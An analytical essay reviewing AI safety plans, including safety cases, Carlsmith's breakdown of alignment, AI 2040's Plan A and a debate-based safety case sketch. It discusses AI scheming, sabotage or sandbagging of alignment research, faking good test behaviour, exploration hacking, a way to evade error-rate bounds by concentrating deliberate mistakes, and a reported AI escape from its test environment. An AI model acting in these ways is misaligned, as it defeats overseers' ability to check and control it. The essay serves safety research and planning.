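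Bowman also proposes a more practical way to rank projects than a full success story. A safety case is a report that argues, with evidence, that a system is safe in a particular situation. He wants the company to keep a small number of detailed draft safety cases, update them often, and judge much of its safety research by how likely it is to end up in one of them. If a draft depends on a monitor that catches sabotage, and nobody has tested the monitor against a model trained to evade it, that test becomes a priority. Because the drafts cover several situations, they are also less likely to tie people to one path. He warns separately that making safety commitments too detailed too early could lead to "needless costly busywork."

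Bowman assumed that Anthropic would keep its promise to stop if its safeguards fell short, and he wanted the company to prepare for that pause. That assumption is now in doubt. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. Anthropic had never adopted Bowman's list as its plan, but the episode suggests a danger separate from anchoring, which is that people may keep the steps of a story that suit them, such as staying at the frontier, and drop the more demanding ones that made those steps safe.

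### Carlsmith's breakdown of the problem

Carlsmith's two goals are to avoid losing control to AI systems and to get the main benefits that superintelligent AI could bring. He would accept safety without the benefits if necessary, and calls that outcome "costly non-failure". People could get many of the benefits without building superintelligent agents, perhaps with narrower systems. But he concentrates on the case where someone does build them, because he thinks that may happen soon.

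The central difficulty is that nobody can safely test the behaviour that matters most. To test directly whether an AI would seize power if it had a real chance, a company would have to give it that chance. The company must instead judge from the AI's behaviour in situations where a takeover couldn't succeed. Carlsmith points out that people make this sort of judgement all the time. He is confident that his best friend wouldn't kill him, although the friend has never had the opportunity. Judging an AI is harder because it may be faking good behaviour and its reasoning may be hard to read.

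He divides the problem into four steps:

1. Make sure the AI follows instructions in situations that are safe to test.
2. Make sure it isn't faking good behaviour in those tests.
3. Learn enough about how AIs carry behaviour into new situations to be justifiably confident that it will follow instructions in dangerous ones.
4. Give it instructions that rule out seizing power.

Excellent test results in the first step are worth little without the second step, because an AI that wanted power would also do well on the tests. The company needs the third step because an AI that isn't faking might still behave differently when it gets a real opportunity. Carlsmith expects the fourth step to be the easiest, because most reasonable instructions already forbid sabotage and takeover.

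Even so, he says that this is "certainly not" a solution in the sense of a detailed, step-by-step plan that people could follow with high confidence, and he isn't sure that it deserves to be called a plan. The first three steps need major scientific progress. He hopes that AI systems will do much of that work, so he can't specify the methods in advance, though he can say what they need to achieve.

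Carlsmith used to find it hard to imagine what solving alignment would involve. With the breakdown, he can ask how each part might be solved and whether solving all of them would be enough. That is most of what advocates of success stories want from a complete path. His breakdown has no dates or named countries, so he has fewer vivid details to become attached to. But without dates, it can't reveal a missed deadline like the one the AI Futures Project found when it wrote about verification.

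Carlsmith mentions the moon landing as a case where engineers succeeded on the first attempt that really counted. NASA had rehearsed nearly everything except the landing itself, which makes the comparison less reassuring for AI. Two months before the landing, the crew of Apollo 10 flew a lunar module to within about 15 kilometres of the surface. Carlsmith explains that rehearsal gets harder with AI because the more capable a system is, the fewer situations there are in which people can test it without giving it a dangerous opportunity, so the tests resemble the real event less as the stakes rise.

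### The step that most of the stories share

Most of these writers expect AI systems to do a large part of the alignment research. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* gives the clearest argument for this. An AI that does alignment research as well as the best human experts should be no harder to build safely than an aligned superintelligence. So if people could build the superintelligence safely on their own, they could also build the research AI, which could then help with the rest. With its help, they might succeed even if they could never have built the superintelligence alone. The argument is convincing about what is possible in principle, but it barely addresses whether there will be enough time.

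The writers differed greatly on how weak this step was. Dai rated the safety problems of the research assistant as "low" in difficulty, the easiest rating in his table. In one scenario in *What success looks like*, developers use a powerful AI to work out how to align later ones, but only after that AI turns out to be well aligned by luck. Convergence Analysis mentioned safety research by AI only as an example of defensive technology. In Karnofsky's story, AIs check each other's work, and he worried that they might collude. One of Hobbhahn's two minimum conditions was that AIs do not scheme successfully.

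Bowman recognised part of the problem. He warned that models might learn to game their rewards, and that people can pay attention to only so much of an AI's work. He also accepted some risk of misalignment in early transformative AI, reasoning that nobody would yet trust it with the highest-stakes decisions. But in his next phase, the same kind of AI does much of the research that has to solve alignment completely, and choosing which of its results to believe looks like a very high-stakes decision.

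Carlsmith covers the risks of automating alignment research most thoroughly. People might be unable to tell good alignment research from bad. The AIs might scheme by sabotaging the research or withholding their best work, and companies might not spend enough time, money or computing power on it. He also divides research by how easily people can check it. Some work only has to improve a measurable score, and some is ordinary science, with experiments and proofs. Conceptual work is the hardest to check because people mostly have to judge whether an argument is right. He therefore suggests automating the experimental work first and using it to build better ways of checking the rest.

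Even an honest AI could fall short at alignment research, because the field is young and has few examples of good research to train on and few experts who can give feedback. Carlsmith takes some comfort in expecting companies to face many of the same problems checking the work when they automate other kinds of research, which gives them commercial reasons to solve those problems. But he warns that companies may automate the other sciences too late to help, after AI has sped up capabilities research, and that some alignment research may be harder to check than work in other fields.

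Scheming makes the comparison with other fields less reassuring, because an AI could work well on capabilities and hold back on alignment. Suppose an AI secretly completes half as many tasks when the work is about alignment. If output is proportional to AI labour, the company needs twice as much labour on alignment to compensate, but it has to notice the shortfall first. It could give the AI matched tasks, some described as capabilities work and others as alignment work, and compare the scores. This works only for tasks that people can score. For conceptual work, nobody would know how much the AI should have produced with full effort.

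Carlsmith sees three ways to automate the research despite this risk. The AIs that people want to use might not scheme, people might detect or prevent the scheming, or people might get good research out of AIs that are scheming. He calls the last option "quite scary", since it probably requires people to be very good at judging the research itself.

On this step, the published stories only partly support the claim that writing one exposes gaps. People can leave a crucial step vague for years while writing stories that depend on it, and the most useful warning came from an essay that analyzed the step in detail without putting it into a story with dates. The writers also aren't independent. Carlsmith thanks Bowman, Karnofsky and Greenblatt, among many others, for comments or discussion. Several of them rely on AI to do alignment research, perhaps because it is the best available route, or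 perhaps because they read each other's drafts and became anchored to it together.

### What the companies have published

Companies have published a good deal about safety since Bowman wrote his list, but less about how the transition ends well. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes two lines of defence against misaligned systems: training the model well, and monitoring and restricting it in case the training fails. Much of the paper is about research not yet done. In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced goals of having an AI research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. The success stories rely on AI that can do this research, but the target dates don't cover when anyone will know how to trust its work.

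The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, asked seven experts to grade nine companies for its July 2026 index. On existential safety, Anthropic and OpenAI got a D+, Google DeepMind got a D, and the other six failed. The reviewers acknowledged some constructive efforts, including OpenAI's call for institutions to govern AI, but judged them "entirely inadequate". One reviewer, David Krueger of the University of Montreal, called the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous" in a comment published with the results. The previous edition was also critical of the companies. Kulp (2025) reported that many of them were pursuing superintelligence without a plan for it.

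These grades don't directly measure whether a company has an actionable plan, because strategy is only one of the four indicators in the category, alongside internal monitoring, technical research and support for outside researchers. The reviewers relied mostly on public evidence, and four companies didn't answer the institute's survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). One of them could have a detailed unpublished plan. But outsiders can't criticise a plan they haven't seen, and the published stories got some of their most useful corrections from outsiders.

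The closest thing to a shared plan is a conditional pause. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have both endorsed having the option to slow or stop frontier development, and that the head of Google DeepMind has said he would support a pause. The pause would take effect only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on terms that everyone could verify. The companies haven't said what would trigger the pause, what would end it, or who would decide. Bowman wrote in 2024 that, of the things Anthropic couldn't provide itself, it most urgently needed widely trusted outside organisations to judge safety claims. Nearly two years later, the pause the companies were proposing still had nobody to judge it.

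## AI 2040: Plan A, the most detailed success story so far

A pause needs a trigger, someone to enforce it and a way to end. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, tries to describe a slowdown that has all three. The group spent most of its time for a year on the scenario. This is the closest thing so far to a trial of the specification requirement, but it tests only the writing, because nobody else paused their research while the team worked.

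### The path from 2029 to 2040

In the scenario, AI becomes the main issue in the 2028 US presidential election. In 2029, the United States and China agree not to race to superintelligence, meaning AI that is better than the best people at everything, faster, and cheaper. Without the agreement, companies would have built it in 2030.

Neither government trusts the other, so the agreement depends on controlling chips. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, explains the procedure in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments first take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few companies can design and a few factories can make. They then trace the existing chips. Most of these are in data centres too large to hide easily, and sales records help locate the rest. The team estimates that tracing would find 98.5 percent of existing chips. The governments move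 the chips they find to sites where inspectors from both countries can see what the chips are doing.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the project, told Lawfare in August that there would be two kinds of data centre. One kind would answer customers' questions, which would stay as private as they are today. Slow connections between its chips would make it very inefficient for training new models. Companies would do their research and training in the other kind and would have to publish everything they did there, so dozens of companies around the world could catch up with the leaders.

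The governments raise the permitted level of AI capability in steps, and around 2035 they stop at systems that match the best human experts. People don't have to trust these systems fully, because guards, restricted network connections and rival AIs keep them inside the data centres. The AIs work on alignment under supervision for about five years. In 2040, people hand over to AIs what Alexander calls the sovereignty layer of government, which includes control of nuclear weapons. Presidents still make policy, but an AI would refuse a launch order from someone attempting a coup. Superintelligence follows soon afterwards.

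The slowdown is slow only compared with the race. Economic output could still double every year during it, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Kokotajlo.

The team has several reasons for not waiting longer. Arms-control agreements tend to lapse, as the last big nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia did in 2026. A government that had hidden 1.5 percent of its chips might use them to build a dangerous system in somewhat more than a decade. As chips and algorithms improve, someone could eventually train such a system on a few scattered machines. According to Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, the team puts the chance that the agreement collapses or becomes seriously impaired within ten years at about 48 percent.

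### What the writers recommend and what they predict

AI 2040: Plan A recommends the agreement, but its writers don't expect it to happen. The events after the agreement are their prediction of its effects. They also gave the American government unusual foresight and determination, while other countries pursue their own interests and cheat when it benefits them.

This treatment of other countries comes from the AI Futures Project's October 2025 essay on scenario scrutiny. The group advises writers to keep asking whether the world is in equilibrium, meaning that everyone has already done whatever best serves their interests. One reader objected that governments often act on ego or whim instead, and cited recent American tariffs as an example.

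The proposal to "beat China in an AGI race" fails the test. Suppose an American company wins by a year. Quoting the writer Gwern, the group asks what the United States would do with that year. It could sabotage Chinese AI programmes, bomb data centres, sell China a licence, or enjoy the economic growth until the Chinese systems arrive. Someone writing the story has to choose among these options, unlike someone arguing for winning in general terms, and none of them settles how the transition ends.

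Combining recommendation with prediction confused many readers. Zvi Mowshowitz, who collected dozens of responses in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), reports that they couldn't tell which parts were goals and which were there for realism. Richard Ngo, who had criticised drafts for the team, made the same complaint and wanted the dates removed. Mowshowitz replied that a story like this needs dates, and that critics would have mocked a version without them.

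The date in the title supports Ngo's argument, because a reader who remembers only the title will take 2040 as the recommendation. Alexander writes that superintelligence arrives so soon after the handover "just for narrative flow". If the AIs said they needed until 2100 to be sure it was safe, he thinks people should wait.

The scenario compares Plan A with four alternatives. The letters A to D come from *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025), in which one of the scenario's authors ordered plans by how much political will they require and how much time they leave for safety work.

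| Plan | In *AI 2040* | In Greenblatt's 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| A | Agree on a verified slowdown with China | About 10 years for safety work, through strong international cooperation |
| B | Slow down, and hold China back with export controls, sabotage or even strikes | 1 to 3 years, secured by the US government |
| C | Slow down by a few months while staying ahead of China | The leading company uses its lead of 2 to 9 months |
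| D | Race as fast as possible | A small team inside a company, with limited computing power |
| S | Shut down frontier AI development | Not included |

Greenblatt's version is useful for ranking research because it doesn't require picking one scenario as the most likely. A safety team that expects Plan D should choose work it can finish with little money and computing power, while a government that expects Plan A can pay for ten years of basic science.

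The team also published more than a dozen supplements, on subjects such as the plan's assumptions, how it compares with the alternatives, and how the agreement might break down. According to *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen wrote the alignment supplement for a different plan, Plan C, in which a responsible company is 1 to 12 months ahead of its rivals. The company prepares until AI has roughly tripled the speed of its research labour. It then gets as much safety work as it can from its AIs while guarding against scheming. Once the AIs are capable enough to run the research themselves, the company pauses, uses most of its lead to make them trustworthy, and hands over to them. Greenblatt and Larsen call the roadmap a very rough draft and say that an AI takeover is arguably the most likely result of following it.

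Plan A allows far more time, but it seems to work out how to track chips in much more detail than how to align AI. Its heading for 2038 is "AI Alignment Is Now a Science", but the story doesn't describe the breakthrough. A year of writing did not fill this gap, though the writers can hardly be blamed, since nobody knows what the breakthrough would be.

### The list of unfinished work

The day after the release, the AI Futures Project published *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, a list of research it would like to see. If writing a complete path exposes gaps, some of them should be on this list. The table sorts a selection of its questions by where they probably came from and whether they would matter if nobody adopted the plan. The origins in the middle column are partly guesswork, since the team has not published a similar list from before it started writing.

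| Question | Probable origin | Value without Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| How can governments cap the number of robots? | The writing | Little |
| How should governments spend a $100 trillion defence budget in the mid-2030s? | The writing | Little at that scale |
| Can researchers find algorithms that help only very large projects? | Probably the writing | Some, in any deal that limits chips |
| Where does teaching people end and persuading them begin? | Known problem, but the plan needs a legal rule | Some |
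| How early can governments tell whether they can stop thieves from copying AI models? | Known problem, but the story gives it a deadline | High |
| How can inspectors check a data centre without seeing private data? | Known before | High |
| How much does AI research slow down with fewer chips? | Known before | High |
| How long do comparable agreements last, and how would China's leaders view this one? | Known before | High for any treaty |

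The research questions that most clearly came from writing the scenario tend to matter only if governments adopt something like Plan A. AI 2040 warns that many of its suggestions are "only relevant in something like a Plan A world". Most of the questions that would be useful under several plans were already familiar.

For example, the plan limits how fast countries can build robots, partly so that no country can suddenly outgrow its rivals. Regulators can add up chips by how many calculations they do per second, but there is no common measure for a warehouse arm and a machine that builds houses. Someone arguing for a slowdown in general terms would probably never notice this problem, and wouldn't need to solve it unless the slowdown happened.

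By contrast, other people already knew about the verification gap that the team noticed while writing. A reader of the list pointed to MIRI's November 2024 report on ways to verify AI agreements. The story was still valuable for drawing the team's attention to the problem, but reading the report might have done the same.

The list is particularly helpful where it separates a date from the assumption behind it. In the story, governments become confident by January 2030 that they can prevent the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI, and they allow development to resume. The project says the story doesn't depend on this date, because governments could stay paused until they were confident. But it considers it "somewhat loadbearing" that they eventually agree on whether theft is possible. Similarly, our family could move on 3 July instead of 30 June, but the solicitors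 must eventually agree that the purchase has gone through.

Dewar's method for testing plans depends on the same distinction, which funders can also use. Research on how to tell whether a model is secure deserves priority, but a delay beyond January 2030 is no reason to give up on the plan.

### How much the chips matter

Much of the plan depends on the list's estimate of how much limiting computing power would slow an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do the research that improves AI and progress keeps accelerating. The project estimates that with a tenth of the computing power for research, the explosion would go six times slower, with an 80 percent chance that the true factor is between 3.5 and 8. Most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how fast software is improving now.

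The project's other figures differ. Kokotajlo, speaking from memory in an interview, told Lawfare that the factor was about 3, which is outside the list's range. Tom Davidson's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, published by Forethought, attributes a factor of about 5 to the team.

If each tenfold increase in computing power multiplies the speed by *k*, then multiplying computing power by *r* multiplies the speed by *k* to the power of log₁₀ *r*. Suppose an explosion would take a year with the chips a country has when the agreement starts. The table shows how long it would take if the agreement collapsed after computing power had grown a hundredfold, and how long it would take a secret project with 1.5 percent of the original chips.

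| Factor for each tenfold change | With 100 times the computing power | With 1.5 percent of it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 41 days | 7 years |
| 3.5 | 30 days | 10 years |
| 6 | 10 days | 26 years |
| 8 | 6 days | 44 years |

No value in the table removes both the danger from secret projects and the danger from a collapse. Secret projects are more dangerous when the factor is low. With a factor of 3, a government that cheated in 2030 could have superintelligence by 2037, before the plan's handover. A high factor makes a collapse more dangerous, because the explosion could be over in days.

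This calculation is much simpler than the team's own model of secret projects. For example, it ignores better algorithms that a secret project could copy from published research, and it assumes that extra chips always help. In the discussion of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a reader objected that some research, such as an experiment that needs a week to run, takes the same time however many chips there are. The times in the middle column are therefore probably too short. Anyone planning to slow AI by limiting chips needs a better estimate of how much extra chips speed up research, so that estimate would be worth funding even if Plan A has no chance.

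### Objections to the design

Davidson mainly criticizes Plan A for creating the conditions for the explosion it is supposed to prevent. The agreement restrains software but lets computing power grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. Davidson compares this to stopping a fire at the city gates and then filling the city with buildings made of dry tinder. Companies must also publish new algorithms that regulators consider too dangerous to use, so a country that broke the agreement could start using them at once.

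The scenario's safeguard is "mutually assured compute destruction". The United States builds its new data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China builds its own in Canada. The chips also stop working without regular encrypted messages from the other side. If either country cheats, the other can shut down or destroy the cheater's data centres.

Davidson doubts that countries would detect cheating and respond within days, and he is even less sure that they would choose to respond. The fear of retaliation that deters nuclear attacks could also stop China from responding by destroying American data centres, because it would lose its own. China would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy. It would end up further behind, with about a tenth of America's computing power instead of about half, because each country would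 keep only the older chips it had in storage.

Kokotajlo describes the safeguard as a fail-safe that the plan could do without, at greater risk. He thinks that if the agreement broke down, the two countries might fire missiles at each other's data centres anyway, and that built-in switches would be less likely to start a war. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a sympathetic review, questions whether speed is the main danger. It argues that researchers would know more about alignment by the time the agreement collapsed, and that nobody would be forced to go at full speed. The first point is a good reply to Davidson, but the second is weaker because the agreement would probably collapse during a conflict, when each side would fear coming second.

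Davidson would instead start by freezing the number of chips and letting software improve slowly. The drawbacks are that better algorithms leak more easily than chips, and that the resulting systems might reason in ways people can't read. But governments that changed their minds could build more data centres, whereas they would be very reluctant to destroy existing ones. He isn't sure which approach is safer. The project's list includes his criticism and a suggested scenario based on limiting chips.

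Davidson could make such precise objections because "AI 2040: Plan A" specifies where the data centres would be and who could destroy them. Hobbhahn hoped for this benefit when he asked companies to publish detailed plans. The team received the objections early because Davidson had commented on a draft.

Another large gap concerns American law. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that he may regret having almost nothing important happen in the story before the agreement with China. He now thinks serious regulation in the US would probably be easier to achieve and would make an agreement more likely. Ngo had argued that the story reinforces the idea of a race with China. Kokotajlo replied that policymakers already think that way and the team wanted to start from that view, but conceded that Ngo might be right.

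The team had considered the idea, since the list published the day after the release included a "domestic-first" version of Plan A. But after a year of working out the path in detail, the team still left this step out of the main story. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement noticed that the story also leaves out the possibility of the government taking over the AI companies. If voters dislike the companies as much as the reader thinks, a candidate in 2028 might win support for a takeover more easily than for a treaty with China.

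People also disagree about the rule that companies must publish their research. At present, outside evaluators have to decide in advance what to ask a company, and the company can remove parts of its answers before publication. If all research were public, outsiders could find problems they hadn't thought to ask about, and a company would find it harder to secretly train a popular chatbot to favour a political candidate.

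But the leading companies would lose the algorithms that keep them ahead, and the United States would lose much of its lead over China. *AI 2040: Plan A* favors the rule only if governments can suppress secret projects, which it treats as uncertain. It suggests research into "filtered transparency", which would reveal less and might be easier to get through Congress.

### Doubts about the premises

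Friedman objects that a scenario can't test a policy if it assumes the political change that the policy requires. He says individual authors gave Plan A a 3 to 15 percent chance of happening. With a 48 percent chance of serious trouble within ten years, the chance that governments adopt the plan and it lasts the decade is about 1.6 to 7.8 percent.

Friedman is right that the story provides little evidence about whether governments would sign. Researchers can still use it to test what would happen if they did. But the odds of governments signing matter for ranking research, because a question that is useful only under Plan A loses most of its expected value if the plan has a 10 percent chance of being adopted.

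Mowshowitz quotes Hobbhahn as first thinking that too many unlikely things had to go right. Hobbhahn then decided that this reflected the difficulty of the problem, and that Plan A was the best plan available. Mowshowitz adds that a scenario in which nothing unlikely happened would be even less likely. That is true of the future in general, but it doesn't make this plan any safer, because the plan's safety depends on how many of the unlikely steps it needs in order to succeed.

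Greenblatt gives a better answer. He thinks the plan is reasonably robust to partial or poor implementation, because verification and strong transparency would achieve a good deal by themselves. If he is right, work on those two parts could pay off in many futures, even though the full story is unlikely. Greenblatt is one of the plan's authors, and the best way to check his claim would be to write a version in which governments adopt only those parts.

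Some of the people Mowshowitz quotes doubt that China would agree, because they expect it to reject any deal that leaves it behind and expect the United States to reject any deal that lets China keep up. Mowshowitz accepts that there may be no terms both countries would sign, but notes that many agreements looked impossible until governments had a strong enough reason to make them.

Another objection is that the scenario neglects slower AI progress. All five plans are responses to superintelligence arriving soon. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, says he would be closer to the scenario's side if he were confident that superintelligence was coming in 2030, and with its critics if he were confident that AI was a normal technology, but he doesn't know which is true. Mowshowitz expects superintelligence soon, but agrees that a plan this disruptive would be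 a very large mistake if superintelligence weren't coming before 2050. Alexander concedes that he is "wrong about everything" if AI brings only a few clever innovations in the 2040s.

Buterin suggests that the two sides agree on triggers now, such as unemployment above 25 percent, and become much more open to a slowdown if enough of them occur. These triggers resemble the minimum results that Simonson and Staw had people set in advance. They would also let people who disagree about the future support the same policy. Mowshowitz likes the idea but doubts that anyone would honour the agreement, since people have ignored earlier warning signs. In the meantime, Buterin favours work that is worth doing whichever side is right, such as secure hardware and protection against pandemics.

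### Attached to the plan or open to others

The follow-up list shows some signs of anchoring. It especially emphasizes scenarios for plans that might compete with Plan A, and scenarios that change one part of it or any of its listed assumptions. Much of the rest is about improving the plan's details. Plan A has become the project's standard of comparison for other ideas, as one would expect after a year of work on it.

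But the first request on the list is for rival scenarios, including an indefinite halt, limits on each country's stock of chips, and a single international project modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. The project also asks for scenarios for worse plans that would be easier to carry out, and is considering cash prizes for useful research. It has kept revising *AI 2040*, with corrections and updates as late as 23 September, according to Timewell's *AI 2040 forecast explained*.

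Any team that publishes a plan will suggest ways to improve it, so how the team responds to events is better evidence than the list. By early August, Kokotajlo had raised his estimate for Plan A from 15 to 18 percent and lowered the one for Plan D from 30 to 20 percent, after an OpenAI system escaped its test environment and hacked another company. He was also encouraged when about 1,000 employees of AI companies called for governments to be able to slow development. But this news was good for the plan, so his reaction doesn't show how he would respond to bad news.

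The team may soon face a harder test of whether it is anchored to Plan A. In *What's the plan for Plan A legislation*, an online discussion, one participant argued that political momentum favoured a shutdown and that people should use it to pursue Plan S. The usual reply is that a complete halt would eventually break down and the race would resume. Nate Soares of MIRI doubts that Plan A would work as written, but thinks that attempting it could produce evidence that persuades governments to switch to Plan S. If support for a shutdown keeps growing, a team that wasn't anchored would shift some of its effort to shutdown problems, such as how to enforce a ban on research without mass surveillance.

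The team could also learn from opponents trying to make the plan fail. Kokotajlo wants policymakers to hold war games on AI plans, and cites the Battle of Midway in 1942 as a warning. In one of Japan's games before the battle, the player commanding the American fleet waited to the north and wrecked the Japanese fleet. The planners dismissed the result because they wrongly believed the Americans didn't know the attack was coming.

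*AI 2040* is a single case without a comparison group. It shows that a team can write a complete path, find new questions by doing so, and still leave out steps that its critics consider important. It can't show what the same people would have found if they had spent the year studying verification or the effect of limiting chips. It would help if another team wrote out Plan S in similar detail and published its own list of open questions, because funders could then start with the questions on both lists.

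## How alignment researchers set priorities from partial plans

Most alignment researchers never write anything as complete as *AI 2040*. Many still reason backward, but from a nearer goal, such as one AI system that a company can safely use. Others loosely sketch several routes and look for shared obstacles. These partial plans take much less work than a full scenario, but they mostly leave out dates and what rivals will do.

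### An argument with blanks in it

Bowman wanted Anthropic to judge research by whether it would end up in a safety case. The UK government's AI Security Institute writes safety case sketches for systems that nobody has built yet. It sets out the argument that a future system is safe, then breaks each claim into smaller ones until each one rests on a piece of evidence. If the evidence doesn't exist, the institute leaves a blank, which becomes a research task.

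Suppose a family has to convince an insurer that its piano will reach the van undamaged. The argument works only if the piano is narrower than the tightest turn on the stairs. Nobody has measured the turn, so someone should measure it. The family can discover that it needs this measurement without planning the rest of the move.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) considers an AI that does research inside an AI company and is slightly better at it than people. The AI might sabotage the research, for example by faking results. Developers would train it through debate, in which two AIs argue about a question, a human judges, and the developers reward the winner. The hope is that true claims are easier to defend than false ones.

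The company would keep the AI in an offline data centre and send it a question. The AI might work for 12 hours on something that would take people a week or two, then send back a research paper. The company would then reset the data centre.

The top claim is that the AI is honest enough not to cause unacceptable harm in this setting. It rests on four others:

1. Training has taught the AI to play the debate game about as well as possible.
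2. An AI that plays this well gives wrong answers in only a small fraction of cases.
3. The fraction stays small during use, because the company keeps training the AI as it works.
4. So few mistakes can't cause unacceptable harm in this setting.

The first claim could fail through exploration hacking, in which an AI avoids trying certain strategies so that training never reinforces them. For example, it might always withhold a good counterargument. Its performance would then level off, and training would look finished. Buhl and colleagues don't know how to rule this out and call it a major gap. One of their six ideas is to freeze one debater, train its opponent further, and see whether the frozen one starts losing.

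The second claim is hard to establish because people can't check the AI's answers directly, so Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an imaginary process in which judges consider every possible argument and counterargument. That process would take far too much work, but a debate between strong players might reach the same answer by following one line of argument, much as a single game of Go is evidence of who plays better.

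This comparison also has gaps. A debater might win with an obfuscated argument, which contains a flaw that neither side can find in a reasonable time. The human judges might share a bias. The full process might be unstable, so that a small change in its inputs reverses the answer. Buhl and colleagues had no evidence on stability and left that box empty.

For the fourth claim, they assume that every mistake is a deliberate step towards sabotage, then ask how many steps sabotage would take. Suppose a run has 1,000 actions and sabotage needs 10 mistakes. If mistakes are independent, the chance of 10 or more in one run is about 1 in 9 million at an error rate of 0.1 percent, and about 54 percent at an error rate of 1 percent. Researchers working on the second claim therefore need to know which of these rates they must achieve.

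However, deliberate mistakes need not be independent. An AI that chose one run in ten at random and took 10 bad actions in it would also have an average error rate of 0.1 percent. It would succeed in a tenth of its runs unless continued training stopped it partway. Buhl and colleagues warn about coordination between runs, but this strategy would work without it. A real safety case would have to limit the number of errors in the worst run as well as the average error rate.

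### What the blanks produced

The sketch led to five areas of research: better debate methods, tests of debate in practice, exploration hacking, settings where a few mistakes are enough to cause disaster, and whether honest answers lead to safe actions. Buhl and colleagues report that writing this partial plan formed the basis of the alignment section of the government institute's research agenda.

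Researchers already knew about several of these problems, such as obfuscated arguments, which Beth Barnes had described in 2020. The sketch showed how the problems depend on one another. A guarantee against exploration hacking is much more useful once developers trust their reward signal, because thorough exploration doesn't help if the judges reward the wrong answers.

The sketch relied on a debate method, still unpublished in May 2025, in which one AI breaks its answer into smaller claims and the other assigns each a probability. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), an annual survey of the field, lists a paper on this method by Jonah Brown-Cohen and Geoffrey Irving among the year's publications. Buhl and colleagues think most of their argument would still hold if a better method replaced this one.

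The argument covers only one system in one building, and none of its four claims addresses competition between companies. A company that keeps its research AI offline and resets it every 12 hours could fall behind one that doesn't. The argument also doesn't hold for the most dangerous systems, which could cause a disaster with very few mistakes. Buhl and colleagues hope that safer early systems will help align these later ones, a step that most of the published success stories also rely on.

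*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases for departing from practice in safety-critical industries, where engineers use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. Alignment researchers mostly use one to justify a finished system when a company deploys it. The criticism applies less to a safety case sketch, which researchers write long before deployment. But Buhl and colleagues started with a solution they favoured, debate, and asked what would make it work. Someone who started with the hazard of sabotage might not have chosen debate.

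### Obstacles that many plans share

John Wentworth's approach is less tied to one solution. In 2021 he published *The Plan*, which had four steps. The first was to sort out confusions about agency, and the second was to build an AI that learns human values. The third was just an ellipsis, and the fourth was "profit". He gave the plan a better than even chance of working in time, although his median estimate for AGI was only 10 to 15 years away.

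Wentworth could leave a step blank because he wasn't trying to make the plan happen. In *Plans Are Predictions, Not Optimization Targets*, from 2022, he contrasts a teenager who wants to become a doctor with someone in 1940 who wants to build a solid-state amplifier. The teenager can follow known steps, but nobody has built a solid-state amplifier yet, and the first attempts have failed for unclear reasons. Wentworth recommends that the inventor work on "robust bottlenecks", problems that block many different approaches. The inventor might, for example, learn to build prototypes quickly and find ways to see electric fields inside materials.

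These tools might have revealed the importance of very pure silicon, which did turn out to be crucial. But Wentworth chose the tools already knowing the outcome, so the example illustrates the method without testing it.

John Wentworth chose natural abstraction as the bottleneck for alignment. This is the question of which features of the world many different minds would come to use as concepts. For example, collisions in a box of gas soon make the paths of individual molecules unpredictable, so a person and a superintelligence would both describe the gas by its energy, volume and number of particles. If most concepts are like this, people are much more likely to find their own concepts inside an AI.

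In *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023), Wentworth argues that several very different approaches all need an answer to this question. People who want to read an AI's internal workings have to know which structures represent concepts, or they will impose their own categories. People who want a mathematical theory of agents have to define what makes one thing a copy of another. People who think we must first improve philosophy need a precise way to say what words mean.

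The result depends heavily on which routes he counts. He leaves out those he expects to fail, including the approach much of the industry takes, which is to reward models for good behaviour and fix problems as they appear. He gave that approach roughly a 10 percent chance. If it is more likely to work than he thinks, natural abstraction may block only a few of the less likely routes. In the earlier example of security and an international agreement, adding one route reversed the ranking, and removing one can do the same.

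He also doubts that people can hand alignment research to AI before they understand the subject better themselves. He compares them to a client who asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink. A better expert wouldn't help this client much. If he is right, understanding is a bottleneck on this route too, though natural abstraction may not be the part people most need to understand.

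Wentworth suggested that if a bottleneck is robust, more researchers should arrive at it as their own work progresses. In 2022 he cited Paul Christiano and Scott Garrabrant as examples. It is unclear whether the prediction has held, because Arb Research's 2025 entry on this work lists only five people but links it to several neighbouring agendas with similar questions.

The method is supposed to keep research useful when plans change. In 2022 Wentworth decided that AI should probably aim at corrigibility (accepting correction) instead of human values. His research barely changed, because he thought both goals required an understanding of abstraction. That may show he had chosen well, but a researcher attached to a favourite problem would also have kept working on it.

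In *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), Wentworth reports that after spending most of two years on "natural latents", a mathematical tool for identifying shared concepts, he is now mainly looking for the next foothold, a search he describes as wide open. Some commenters thought he was jumping from a few examples to a very general theory. One objected that concepts such as love and humour may depend on having a human kind of mind, so an AI might not share them.

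Looking for shared bottlenecks helps researchers judge how important a problem is, but even a problem that blocks every good plan can be a poor choice if nobody can solve it soon enough. In 2024, Wentworth and a colleague estimated that they would have to become three to four times as productive to feel roughly on track. Wentworth intends to keep working mostly on foundations even if powerful AI arrives soon.

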